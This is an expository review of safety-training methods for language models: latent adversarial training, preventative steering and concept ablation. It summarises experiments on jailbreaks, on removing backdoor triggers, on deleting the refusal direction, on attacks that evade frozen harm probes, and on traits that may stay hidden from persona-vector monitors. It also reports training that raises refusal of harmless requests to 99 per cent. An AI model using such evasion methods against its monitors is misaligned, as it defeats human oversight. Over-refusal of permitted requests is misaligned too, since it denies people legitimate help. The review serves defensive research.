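Unlike representation rerouting, latent adversarial training constrains the model's answer rather than its activations, so the evasion that defeated the frozen probe does not help the model meet the training objective. But the training covers only the perturbations that the optimiser tries, and attackers can try others.

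### One training step

Split the model at some layer, so that *f* turns a prompt *x* into activations and *g* turns those activations into an answer. Let *y* be the wanted answer, *θ* the weights, *L* the loss, and *δ* an addition to the activations. In 2024, Casper and colleagues trained models on the objective

min over *θ* of Σ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*( *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y* ),

where the sum runs over the training examples and *ε* limits the length of *δ*. To approximate the inner maximum, an optimiser follows the gradient of the loss with respect to *δ* for a few steps, and shortens *δ* to length *ε* whenever it grows longer. Training then holds *δ* fixed and changes the weights to make *y* more likely. The next batch gets a new search against the changed weights.

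This form is untargeted, so developers don't need examples of the failure they want to prevent, but the search may find perturbations that only make the model write nonsense. The targeted form that Sheshadri and colleagues introduced pairs each prompt with a safe answer and a harmful answer *ỹ*, and searches for the *δ* that makes *ỹ* most likely. In their comparison, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

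Assogba and colleagues used a typical targeted set-up in 2026. The search raises the loss on the safe answer minus the loss on the harmful one, *L*(*y*) − *L*(*ỹ*), and the weight updates lower it. Suppose the loss is 1 on the safe answer and 4 on the harmful one, so the difference is −3. If the search finds a perturbation that swaps the two losses, the difference becomes +3, and the weight updates push it back down. The search takes 16 steps, acts on the embeddings and on layers 8, 16 and 24, and has a norm bound of 6.0. Four weight updates follow each search, and training runs for 500 steps.

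### The safety margin under a push

A linear example shows what such training can guarantee. Let the model's safety margin be *m* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation, and suppose that it refuses a harmful request when *m* is positive. An addition *δ* changes the margin by *w* · *δ*. The worst addition of length *ε* points directly against *w*, and leaves a margin of

*m* − *ε*|*w*|.

With a margin of 5 and a weight norm of 2, the worst addition of norm 2 reduces the margin to 5 − 4 = 1, so the model still refuses. At norm 3 the margin is 5 − 6 = −1, and the model complies. The margin reaches zero at norm 2.5. A developer who searched only up to norm 2 would find no failure and have no reason to train further.

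A perturbation's direction matters as much as its size. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so a random perturbation of norm 3 would shift this margin by only about 0.09. This is why the method has to search for perturbations, and why Casper and colleagues used random ones of the same size as a control.

The example also shows why a fresh search partly answers the evasion objection. Let *h* = (2.5, 0), *w* = (2, 0) and *b* = 0, which again gives a margin of 5. The push (−3, 0) lowers it to −1. If training against that push rotated both vectors by 90 degrees, to *h* = (0, 2.5) and *w* = (0, 2), the push would no longer have any effect, but the model would be just as fragile. A new search would find (0, −3), which lowers the margin to −1 again. The search is guided by the answer, so it doesn't depend on knowing where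 the model represents harm.

Training can also make a model pass the test without making it safer against real prompts. Suppose the early layers make the activation ten times larger, (25, 0), and the later layers use a weight ten times smaller, (0.2, 0). The margin is still 5, but the worst addition of norm 3 now leaves 4.4. The model would answer every prompt as it did before, including every jailbreak. The objective allows this rescaling, though it is not a reported result, and comparing the lengths of activations before and after training would detect it. A norm bound therefore means little without the scale of the activations. Casper and colleagues found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

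In a real network the margin is curved, so the initial gradient may not point toward the worst perturbation. Sixteen steps find a bad perturbation within the bound, but not necessarily the worst one. A search at layer 8 affects every later layer, but only in ways that a small perturbation at layer 8 can produce. An attack may change the activations at layer 20 in other ways. The bound also includes some activations that correspond to no real input, as Casper and colleagues point out. They clip each perturbed value to the range seen in the current batch to keep the search near realistic states.

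### The untargeted experiments of 2024

To test whether protection extends beyond the perturbations searched during training, Casper and colleagues planted trojans in three kinds of model and then trained the models on clean data. They compared perturbing a hidden layer with perturbing the input, or the token embeddings in the language models. The training included neither the trojans' triggers nor the attacks kept for testing.

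Perturbing a hidden layer during training, rather than the input, gave a large advantage on some image tests and a small one on text. For an image classifier, the researchers plotted accuracy on normal images against accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks, and measured the area under the curve formed by the best trade-offs. Perturbing a hidden layer improved this area by 68 per cent more than perturbing the input. The advantage was also 68 per cent against trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5 per cent against those triggered by a natural feature of the image. For a model that classifies descriptions of injuries, it was 1.1 per cent against human-written attacks and 1.0 per cent against trojans.

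For text generation, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight trojans, keywords that each made the model produce a nonsense string. They then trained it on desirable examples while perturbing layer 4 of 32. This removed the trojans better than perturbing the embeddings did when they used one dataset, but removed the same trojans less well when they used another. In some configurations, every kind of perturbation, including random ones, made the model more likely to produce a planted string after its keyword.

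These failures limit the claim that a search will find whatever is hidden. The perturbation that most easily spoiled a good answer at layer 4 may have had little to do with the trojans, in which case the weight updates repaired something else. Casper and colleagues also didn't test the method against jailbreaks, the problem most developers care about, and left that to later work.

### Jailbreaks and backdoors under a targeted search

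Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks next. They generated harmful requests with one language model, harmful answers with another and refusals with a third. For Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with training that also perturbed the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. This training perturbed only the prompt tokens, and each layer had its own bound on perturbation size.

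| Llama-3-8B, per cent | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: no attack | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the answer's opening words | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Gradient search for added tokens | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus gradient search | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
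| Compliance with harmless requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Training included none of these attacks, so protection against perturbations inside the model carried over to text. The Llama-3 comparison can't show how much of that protection came from perturbing the hidden layers, because the embeddings were perturbed too. On Llama-2 the researchers tested the two separately, and adding hidden-layer perturbations gave the best average robustness. That run needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than a method that searches for adversarial text during training. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand. One asked about the history of petrol bombs for a school lesson and then asked how people make them.

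Their backdoor experiment bears more directly on hidden routes. They took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a secret keyword appeared. They tried to remove the backdoors using only general examples of harmful and harmless text, without the keyword or the backdoored answers. They trained the models for 1,024 steps with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, either with or without a search for perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving higher scores to safer ones.

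| Keyword | Before repair, with keyword | DPO, with keyword | DPO and search, with keyword | DPO and search, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone did little to remove some backdoors and strengthened another, because the trigger keyword never appeared in training and the computation that produces the harmful response stayed inactive. The search for internal perturbations could activate that computation, or one close enough to it, without the keyword. This is the best evidence that searching inside a model can repair a failure whose trigger is unknown. The search required a rough idea of the harmful response, which the untargeted experiments lacked.

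Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a model behaves well until it sees a trigger. That claim looks premature, because the last two columns show that the keyword still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points after the repair. Part of the drop may come from the odd string in the prompt, which could worsen an answer even in a model that never had a backdoor. But for the apple-juice keyword, the drop is large enough to suggest that some of the backdoor survived.

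### Unlearning and recovery by fine-tuning

The same researchers added the search to methods for removing knowledge. In one test, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget *Harry Potter*, then measured its familiarity with the books using prompts unlike those in training. Adding the search reduced familiarity from 0.038 to 0.012 when the questions were in Spanish, and from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of the books. The original model scored 0.683 and 0.575 on the same two tests. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 45.6 to 43.9 per cent.

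In another test, they removed hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B, then attacked the model by fine-tuning its weights. The attack was very light, with up to 20 training steps on a single batch of two examples. It recovered on average 74.7 per cent of the performance that unlearning had removed when the unlearning was done without the search, and 59.9 per cent when it was done with the search.

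The model trained with the perturbation search resisted fine-tuning somewhat better, but it still regained most of the lost performance. As with rerouting, the knowledge must have survived in some form. The weaker version of the evasion objection therefore holds here, since training made the knowledge harder to use without removing it. There is little reason to expect more from the training objective, which covers only good behaviour under small changes to the activations with the weights held fixed, while fine-tuning changes how every later layer uses those activations. Sheshadri and colleagues accordingly say their results support, but don't confirm, the hypothesis that the method removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour.

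### Protection that extends to harmless requests

By 2026, other researchers were using latent adversarial training as a baseline for newer defences. Assogba and colleagues compared it with rerouting on four models and twelve jailbreaks. Safety in their table is 100 minus the average harmfulness score of the answers, and utility is the average of the scores for knowledge, instruction-following and fluency.

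| Model | Original: safety / utility | Rerouting: safety / utility | Latent adversarial training: safety / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 86.2 / 50.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

The utility metric somewhat underrates rerouting, because the researchers judged fluency on answers to harmful requests, where a circuit breaker produces nonsense by design. This doesn't explain why Llama's score for following ordinary instructions fell from 84.5 to 17.4 after latent adversarial training. The same settings barely lowered Qwen's score but also protected it less. A perturbation with a norm of 6.0 may be large for one model and small for another, and the researchers describe a single configuration for all four models.

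The paper's own defence steers activations at inference using features from a sparse autoencoder. When limited to settings that lowered no utility score by more than ten points, it reached safety scores between 63 and 74. Latent adversarial training scored higher on safety on every model, but on three of the four it lowered at least one utility score by more than ten points.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, measured a different side effect, the refusal of harmless requests. They gave Qwen3-8B a thousand harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions about chemistry or computer security, chosen because aligned models tend to refuse them. The original model refused 53 per cent of them. After targeted latent adversarial training it refused 99 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost full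 compliance with harmless requests, but they tested another model and used requests that GPT-4 wrote to resemble the harmful ones in style.

The margin example suggests how this can happen. To withstand a push of norm 3, a harmful request at 5 needs a margin above 6. Adding 2 to the constant *b* raises its margin to 7, which is enough. But the constant applies to every prompt, so a harmless request at −1 rises to 1, and the model refuses that too. Unless the training data penalise refusing harmless requests, the model can easily learn to withstand the search by becoming more reluctant to answer in general.

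Merzouk and colleagues also tried a variant without harmful requests. They trained the model to disagree with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while a search pushed it towards agreement. Within 30 steps, this reduced the success of six kinds of attack on Qwen3-8B to nearly zero, while refusals of the harmless requests rose only to 66 per cent. On Mistral-7B, after eight steps with the same settings, the success rate of a gradient search fell from 78 to 3 per cent, but that of prompts rewritten by another model fell only from 73 to 25 per cent.

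If training a model to disagree with a statement about insults protects it from requests for weapons, protection can extend far beyond the examples searched. But the paper's control runs are a reason for caution, because training on shuffled answers, or on statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests, also eventually lowered attack success, though it severely reduced general ability. The relevant statements did better because they preserved that ability.

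When the researchers perturbed one place at a time in this variant, layers 8 to 16 gave the most protection, and the embeddings and final layers gave much less. Raising the norm bound helped up to about 1, with diminishing returns after that. Either training on larger perturbations teaches the model little more, or a 16-step search seldom makes good use of the larger bound. These explanations have different implications for an attacker who searches for more steps, and the results for different norm bounds can't separate them on their own.

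### The refusal direction after training

Earlier work found that chat models represent refusal largely along one direction, and that deleting this direction makes them comply. The attack removes the activation's entire component along that direction (*w* in the margin), however large it is, so the change need not stay within any norm bound. This makes the attack a natural test of whether training protects a model outside the region searched.

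Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. One was the released model, one had further training with perturbed embeddings, and one had further training with perturbations at layer 4, following Casper and colleagues. To find each version's refusal direction *r*, scaled to length 1, they averaged the activations at the last token of 100 harmful instructions in layer 14 and subtracted the average for 100 harmless ones. They then replaced every activation *x*, at every layer and token, with

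*x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*,

and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Refusals after deleting its own direction | 95% interval | Variation in the first component | In the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% | 49% | 5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% | 44% | 5% |
| Perturbed layer 4 | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% | 54% | 20% |

The last two columns come from a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Abbas and colleagues applied it to the differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Latent adversarial training concentrated these differences, with two directions explaining about 74 per cent of the variation, up from 54 per cent in the released model. They had expected the training to spread refusal over many directions.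 Layer 14 was still the best place to attack, so the training hadn't moved refusal to another layer.

When refusal was deleted using a vector computed from each model's own activations, the model trained at layer 4 still refused 88 times, compared with 106 for the released model. Chance could plausibly produce a gap this small, and the comparison changes both the model and the vector. The layer-4 model's vector was the most effective against all three versions, but when the released model's vector was used on all of them, the layer-4 model held up better than the released one. The training seems to have made the model marginally more robust to a given vector while also giving the attacker a more effective vector to use.

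Abbas and colleagues therefore conclude that the trained model may be safer against known attacks and more exposed to attacks built for it. They found a larger difference between the two kinds of training, with embedding perturbations preserving more than twice as many refusals as layer 4 perturbations. They tested one model and one way of deleting refusal. They also used the untargeted method, and a targeted search for perturbations that switch refusal off might give a different result. An attack on both leading components would also be worth trying, since the second holds a fifth of the variation and deleting a single direction may leave much of that in place.

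The concentration is somewhat reassuring about obfuscation, because latent adversarial training didn't spread out or hide the refusal representation, and a simple difference of averages still found it. But we would expect this training to strengthen the refusal representation, so the result doesn't show whether the processing behind harmful answers has become harder to find.

### A longer search against a monitor

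Bailey and colleagues adapted the search to keep a model's internal representations readable, and called the method obfuscated adversarial training. An optimiser searches for changes to the prompt's embeddings that produce harmful output while lowering a frozen probe's score, and training updates the model so that the probe still detects the harm. A case study on LessWrong examined two adapters trained this way, one for Llama 3.2 1B and one for the 3B version, each with six probes.

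The attacker in this study knows the model and all the probes. Each attack optimises the embeddings towards a fixed harmful answer while lowering the probes' scores. The size limit stays the same, and only the number of search steps grows. An automatic judge scores the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 0 to 1.

| Search steps | 1B: answers detected | 1B: harmfulness | 3B: answers detected | 3B: harmfulness |
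|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 0.68 | 61.7% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.7% | 0.73 | 35.0% | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0% | 0.77 | 13.3% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

The probes detected every response when the attack optimised only for the harmful answer, however long the search. They failed only when the attack also optimised against them, and a longer search then produced harmful answers that the probes did not detect. These attacks were large edits, changing the outputs of the adapted modules by roughly 75 to 80 per cent of their normal size at 256 steps.

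Part of each adapter in the case study writes to the residual stream along the direction that the probes read. Deleting that part lowered the probes' scores at every attack length, so it does make harm more visible. In the 1B model, this part's response grew under attack, but the attack's effect on the activations grew much faster. In the 3B model, long attacks also weakened the response itself, to about a third of its level on an unmodified prompt. The visible signal faded while the harmful behaviour remained, so an attacker, rather than training, produced activation obfuscation.

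The attacker here succeeded by searching for longer within the same size limit, whereas the attacker in the margin example succeeded by pushing further than the training search had gone. A norm bound therefore describes only part of what a defence has been tested against. It is unknown how much harder the training made the attack, because the study had only one adapter for each model size, each from a single training run, and no matched adapter trained without the adversarial search. The attacks also changed embeddings directly, and the same states might be much harder to reach by typing ordinary text.

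## Preventative steering: whether supplying a trait stops the model from learning it

Unlike latent adversarial training, preventative steering is used with training data that reward the unwanted trait. The model might therefore learn the trait anyway, in a form that the persona vector doesn't supply.

### How researchers compute the vector, and why they remove it

Grant and colleagues, some of whom work at Goodfire, studied the method in detail. Their main example is an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model with 28 layers. To compute the vector, they asked the model questions that tend to bring out malice. It answered each question twice, once under instructions to be an evil assistant and once under an instruction to be a helpful one. Another language model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if the first scored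 at least 50 and the second scored less than 50. Subtracting the average activations on the neutral answers from those on the evil ones gave a persona vector *v* for each layer. During fine-tuning, they replaced the activation *h* at layer 20 with

*h* + *εv*

at every token, where *ε* is the steering intensity. The vector stays fixed, and only a set of low-rank adapters learns.

Training adjusts the weights until they and the vector together predict the evil text, so removing the vector leaves only the weights' contribution. If the vector stayed, it would steer the finished model towards evil.

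The toy loss that illustrated McGrath's principle also shows what happens when the vector supplies too much. The data still show one unit of the trait, but now the weights have only one way to learn it. If *a* is the amount they have learned and *e* the amount that the vector supplies, the loss becomes

*L* = ½(*a* + *e* − 1)².

Its slope with respect to *a* is *a* + *e* − 1, so gradient descent moves *a* until it equals 1 − *e*. As before, training ends at *a* = 1 without steering (*e* = 0) and at *a* = 0 with *e* = 1. With *e* = 2, the vector supplies more of the trait than is in the data, and training ends at *a* = −1. Once the vector is removed, the model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

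The end point is the same wherever *a* starts, so steering should remove a trait the model already has about as well as it prevents a new one.

### The evil persona

The main training set contained 4,681 extremely malicious answers. One of them recommends gaslighting, isolation and threats to a user who asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives. After three passes over these data with no defence, the model's evil score averaged 91.7 over 200 answers to new questions. With steering at *ε* = 2, it averaged 33.3, but scores varied widely, and 30 per cent of the steered model's answers still scored 50 or more. On a milder dataset, steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

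Stronger steering prevents nearly all of the evil but also stops the model from learning other things. Grant and colleagues measured this by putting every evil answer in capital letters, so that the data taught a harmless habit along with the trait. An ideal defence would block the trait but still let the model learn to write in capitals.

| Steering intensity | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
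|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

No setting in the table prevents most of the evil without also weakening the harmless habit of writing in capitals. The near-complete defence at intensity 9 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also learned little of that habit from the same examples.

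The researchers compared steering with inoculation prompting, which replaces the vector with an instruction that asks the model for the unwanted trait during training and is dropped afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this can stop a model from learning a backdoor even when the developer doesn't know the trigger, provided the instruction says that the bad behaviour follows "an unusual token". When Grant and colleagues chose one of three instructions at random for each example, the evil score was 31.6. Using a single fixed instruction reduced it to 1.7, but in the capitals test a single instruction also blocked nearly all the capitals.

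The trade-off may be milder in other set-ups. Riché and colleagues compared four existing methods in nine experiments that each paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs, although the confidence intervals were wide.

The two methods differ most on models that already have the trait. Grant and colleagues took the model that had scored 91.7 and trained it further on the same data. Compared with further training without a defence, steering reduced the score by 61.0 points at *ε* = 2 and by 88.4 points at *ε* = 9, while the three instructions reduced it by 0.7. At each steering intensity they tried on both this model and a fresh one, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that steering prevented in the fresh model, as the toy loss predicts.

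### How the vector changes the training signal

To find out how steering works, the researchers measured which way training would push the activations. At each token, the vector −∂*L*/∂*h* gives the direction in which changing the activation *h* directly would lower the loss fastest. They computed the cosine similarity between this vector and the persona vector, then averaged it over tokens. The average is positive when training amplifies the trait and negative when training weakens it.

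On the evil data, the average push towards evil was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the vector in place, so steering reversed it. The three inoculation instructions brought it close to zero (0.0023). A random vector of the same length produced a push against its own direction but did not reverse the push towards evil.

These cosines are tiny because most of the gradient is unrelated to the trait. Even the change that steering makes to the gradient has at most about 8 per cent of its squared size along the persona vector. To test whether this small component matters, the researchers altered it directly, at every layer and token, over a single pass through the data.

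| Change to the gradient along the evil vector | Evil data, no steering | Evil data, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 23.6 |
| Always weaken the trait | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Always amplify the trait | 96.1 | 91.5 |

Forced amplification on harmless data produced an evil score of 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect on the unsteered model. The sign of the component can therefore determine whether a model acquires the trait. But forced amplification on the evil data cut the coherence of the answers from 89.4 to 31.0. Forcing either sign for longer than one pass drove the activations so far from their usual range that the model stopped producing sensible text.

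Removing the component is not a defence by itself, but removing it during steering raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, still less than half of the undefended score. So part of steering's protection comes from reversing the push along the persona vector, and part comes from something the researchers have not identified. When they removed the component during inoculation prompting, the score barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.1.

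If steering worked only by leaving the weights less to learn, the vector should lower the loss on the evil text. Inoculation prompting does lower it, from 3.703 to 3.358. Steering lowers it only at intensities up to about 1, and at *ε* = 2 raises it to 3.968, about as much as a random vector does. Yet the trained model's evil score keeps falling as the intensity rises, from 63.3 at *ε* = 1 to 2.8 at *ε* = 9. At the intensities that protect well, the vector adds more of the trait than the model needs to fit the text, so training works against the vector, which falls some way short of McGrath's ideal of not fighting backpropagation.

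The toy loss describes this regime fairly well. With *e* = 2, the push on *a* starts at −1 and fades to 0 as the weights adapt. In the real model, the cosine with the vector in place moved toward zero over the run, from −0.0226 to −0.0040. The model's own activations also settled, which suggests a stable end point. At an extreme intensity of 100, the model reached no such end point and produced gibberish.

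The toy loss also predicts that when *a* has reached −1 and the vector is removed, the data will pull on the weights with a force of 2, twice the original pull. Grant and colleagues saw the same tendency: the cosine measured without the vector grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308 during steered training. The vector therefore protects the model only while it is applied, and a developer who later trains the model on similar data without it should expect a strong push back towards the trait.

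### Hallucination, new facts and harmless data

Results for other traits and models vary widely. The table gives trait scores after training on data that show the trait. The steering intensity and the number of inoculation instructions differ from row to row. Where possible, the researchers chose them so that the two methods interfered with a harmless habit to a similar degree.

| Trait and model | Before training | No defence | Steering | Inoculation prompting |
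|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

Steering barely reduces hallucination, the habit of inventing facts, even at *ε* = 9. The gradient did not indicate this weakness, because the hallucination vector reversed the push along its own direction, just as the evil vector did. In Qwen3-4B, however, the push along the hallucination vector was already negative before steering, so there was no amplifying signal to reverse. Steering reduced the score only from 99.2 to 98.5, while inoculation prompting reduced it to 56.3. The model can evidently learn to hallucinate in ways that this vector doesn't supply, which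 is the gap in coverage that sceptics expect.

Persona Vectors reports more success against hallucination in a follow-up experiment, though on a different kind of data. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each phrased as 20 questions and answers. Because the facts were new to the model, learning to state them could also teach it to state things it doesn't know. Ordinary fine-tuning did increase hallucination. Preventative steering at an intensity of 1.25 kept hallucination at its original score of about 20, and the model answered 79 per cent of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93 per cent without steering and about 6 per cent before training. Subtracting the vector after training instead also brought hallucination down to 20, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 per cent.

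This contrast fits Nanda's condition that the model needs a harmless way to fit the data. The model can learn 1,000 facts without learning to fabricate, which is hardly possible when it is trained to imitate fabricated answers. But the data may not explain the whole contrast, because the follow-up steered every layer and Grant and colleagues steered only one. Steering the same layers on both datasets would show how much the data matter.

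The follow-up also tried steering on medical conversations that don't encourage any of the traits. Evil stayed at zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. General knowledge hardly changed. The toy loss predicts the fall, because when the data show none of the trait and the vector supplies some, training has to push *a* below its starting point. The fall in sycophancy may be welcome, but it means the vector changes a model even when the data don't encourage the trait.

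### Effects on refusals

The vector's side effects depend on what it represents besides the trait it is named for. Tang and colleagues trained three models on hallucination data and on sycophancy data while steering one layer at intensities from 0 to 3. They then measured whether the models refused harmful requests, which neither dataset was about.

| Model trained on hallucination data | HarmBench attack success, no steering | Attack success at intensity 3 | Hallucination score at intensity 3 |
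|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector did far more to preserve refusals than to prevent hallucination. Most of the effect on refusals came at intensities up to 1.25, when the hallucination score was still above 96 per cent in every model. This is partly because training on the hallucination data had itself damaged refusals. Without steering, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was 72 per cent after training on hallucination data and 20 per cent after sycophancy data. One guess is that the hallucination vector mostly represents a willingness to answer anything. Supplying that willingness during training would leave the model more inclined to refuse, but the model would still learn to make things up.

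The improvement in safety doesn't hold on every test. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest levelled off at roughly 25 to 30 per cent, although HarmBench attacks had almost stopped working. Steering against sycophancy gave mixed results. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success ended where it began, and unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

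Each of these figures comes from a single run without confidence intervals, so the small changes may be noise. The fall from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent is less likely to be noise, especially since the other two models also showed large falls. General knowledge and coherence stayed almost constant throughout, so a developer who checked only those and the trait would have missed the change in refusals.

### Whether the trait is hidden

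Steering might only teach the model to be evil when the vector is present, so that it seems harmless afterwards because the cue is gone. If any vector could serve as the cue, a random one should protect as well as the evil one. Grant and colleagues tried a random vector and a sycophancy vector, both scaled to the evil vector's length. Models trained with them kept 98 and 95 per cent of the undefended model's evil score, respectively. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, in which any vector can serve as the cue.

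Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, gave a less reassuring result. All the training used "You are an LLM chatbot." With Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Most of what steering had failed to prevent was therefore tied to the training context. This may simply be because a weakly learned trait is more fragile in an unfamiliar setting. Either way, a developer who tested only with the default prompt would have seen a nearly harmless model and missed that the training prompt, a single ordinary sentence, brought the score back to 33.3.

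The toy loss also implies that the weights have nothing left to learn at the intensity where the loss is lowest. In the real model that intensity was about 0.75, yet training at *ε* = 1 still gave an evil score of 63.3. This failure bears on concealment, but a fairly innocent explanation is that the vector adds the same amount at every token, while the evil text expresses the trait strongly at some tokens and not at all at others. An intensity that is right on average would then be too low at the tokens where the trait matters most.

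The more worrying explanation is that the vector covers only part of the trait. Let *b* be the amount learned of the part it misses, so that the loss becomes

*L* = ½(*a* + *e* − 1)² + ½(*b* − 1)²,

and suppose that the finished model shows *a* + *b*. Training takes *b* to 1 at every intensity. With *e* = 1, the model ends with *a* = 0 and still shows one unit of the trait. With *e* = 2, it ends with *a* = −1 and shows none, because the two parts cancel. The model would have learned the missing part completely and offset it, and anything that disturbed the offset would bring the trait back.

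One measurement is at least compatible with this. Grant and colleagues ran the finished models on the same evil text, without adding any vector, and compared their activations along the persona vector. The undefended model's activations were 5.7 units higher than the original model's, and the steered model's were 7.0 units lower. The researchers take this to mean that steering made the model less disposed to evil. But the steered model's evil score was 33.3 and the original model's was 0, so a monitor based on the persona vector would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

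This resembles the shift that stopped a frozen probe from firing, although here the training didn't penalise a probe's score. A new threshold or a newly trained probe might still separate evil text from harmless text in the steered model. To test for an offset, researchers could add the missing 7.0 units back to the steered model's activations, which would return them to the original model's level. If the evil score then rose well above 33.3, the model had learned more of the trait than its behaviour showed.

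Work on inoculation prompting gives a further reason to check whether the model has still learned the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a model trained with inoculation can still behave badly when the context contains certain cues. In one test, a cue triggered the behaviour almost every time in the inoculated model, compared with 31 per cent of the time in a model trained without inoculation. With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour returned only under system prompts very similar to that prompt. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revive such behaviour most strongly when they bring the model's activations closest to their state under the inoculation prompt.

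Steering may be less exposed to this problem, because users can't enter a vector through a chat window. Riché and colleagues make a similar argument for their method, which supplies the trait through an adapter that they remove after training. However, the finding about activations suggests that a prompt doesn't have to reproduce the original cue. Harmless-looking text that moved the activations towards *h* + *εv* might restore the conditions under which the steered model learned to predict evil answers.

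No published experiment seems to have searched for a hidden trait after long preventative steering. In the closest test, Riché and colleagues looked for innocent prompts, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant," that bring back a suppressed trait. They included models trained with preventative steering, but by default they trained these for only one pass over the data.

The main runs by Grant and colleagues lasted three passes, or about 440 updates. During these runs, the steered model's evil score rose early and then levelled off, while the score under inoculation prompting kept climbing. After a single pass in their shorter runs, the score was 23.6 with steering and 1.2 with inoculation prompting, compared with 33.3 and 31.6 after three passes. The shorter runs show a similar pattern, but they used a different learning rate schedule, so the comparison is only suggestive. The effect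 of steering seems to weaken less than that of inoculation prompting as training continues, but a plateau over a few hundred updates is little evidence of what would happen over tens of thousands.

A proper test would keep the vector in place for many more training passes, then vary the system prompt and restore the lost activation along the persona vector. It would also fine-tune the steered model on a few evil examples without the vector. If the trait came back much faster than a fresh model learns it, the steered model had probably kept some of it.

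## Concept-ablation fine-tuning: whether training finds another way to encode the concept

Concept-ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training, whereas preventative steering adds it. If the concept would help the model fit the data, training with ablation may therefore find another way to encode it.

### Projecting a concept out

Researchers get the directions either from a sparse autoencoder or by comparing activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run. For the comparison, they use principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the activation differences vary most.

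Let the columns of a matrix *V* be the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. During fine-tuning, the researchers replace the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*h*).

*V*ᵀ*h* measures how far the activation extends along each direction, and multiplying by *V* turns those amounts back into a vector to subtract. By the chain rule, the gradient goes through the same projection on its way back. If *g*′ is the gradient with respect to *h*′, earlier layers receive

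*g* = *g*′ − *V*(*V*ᵀ*g*′).

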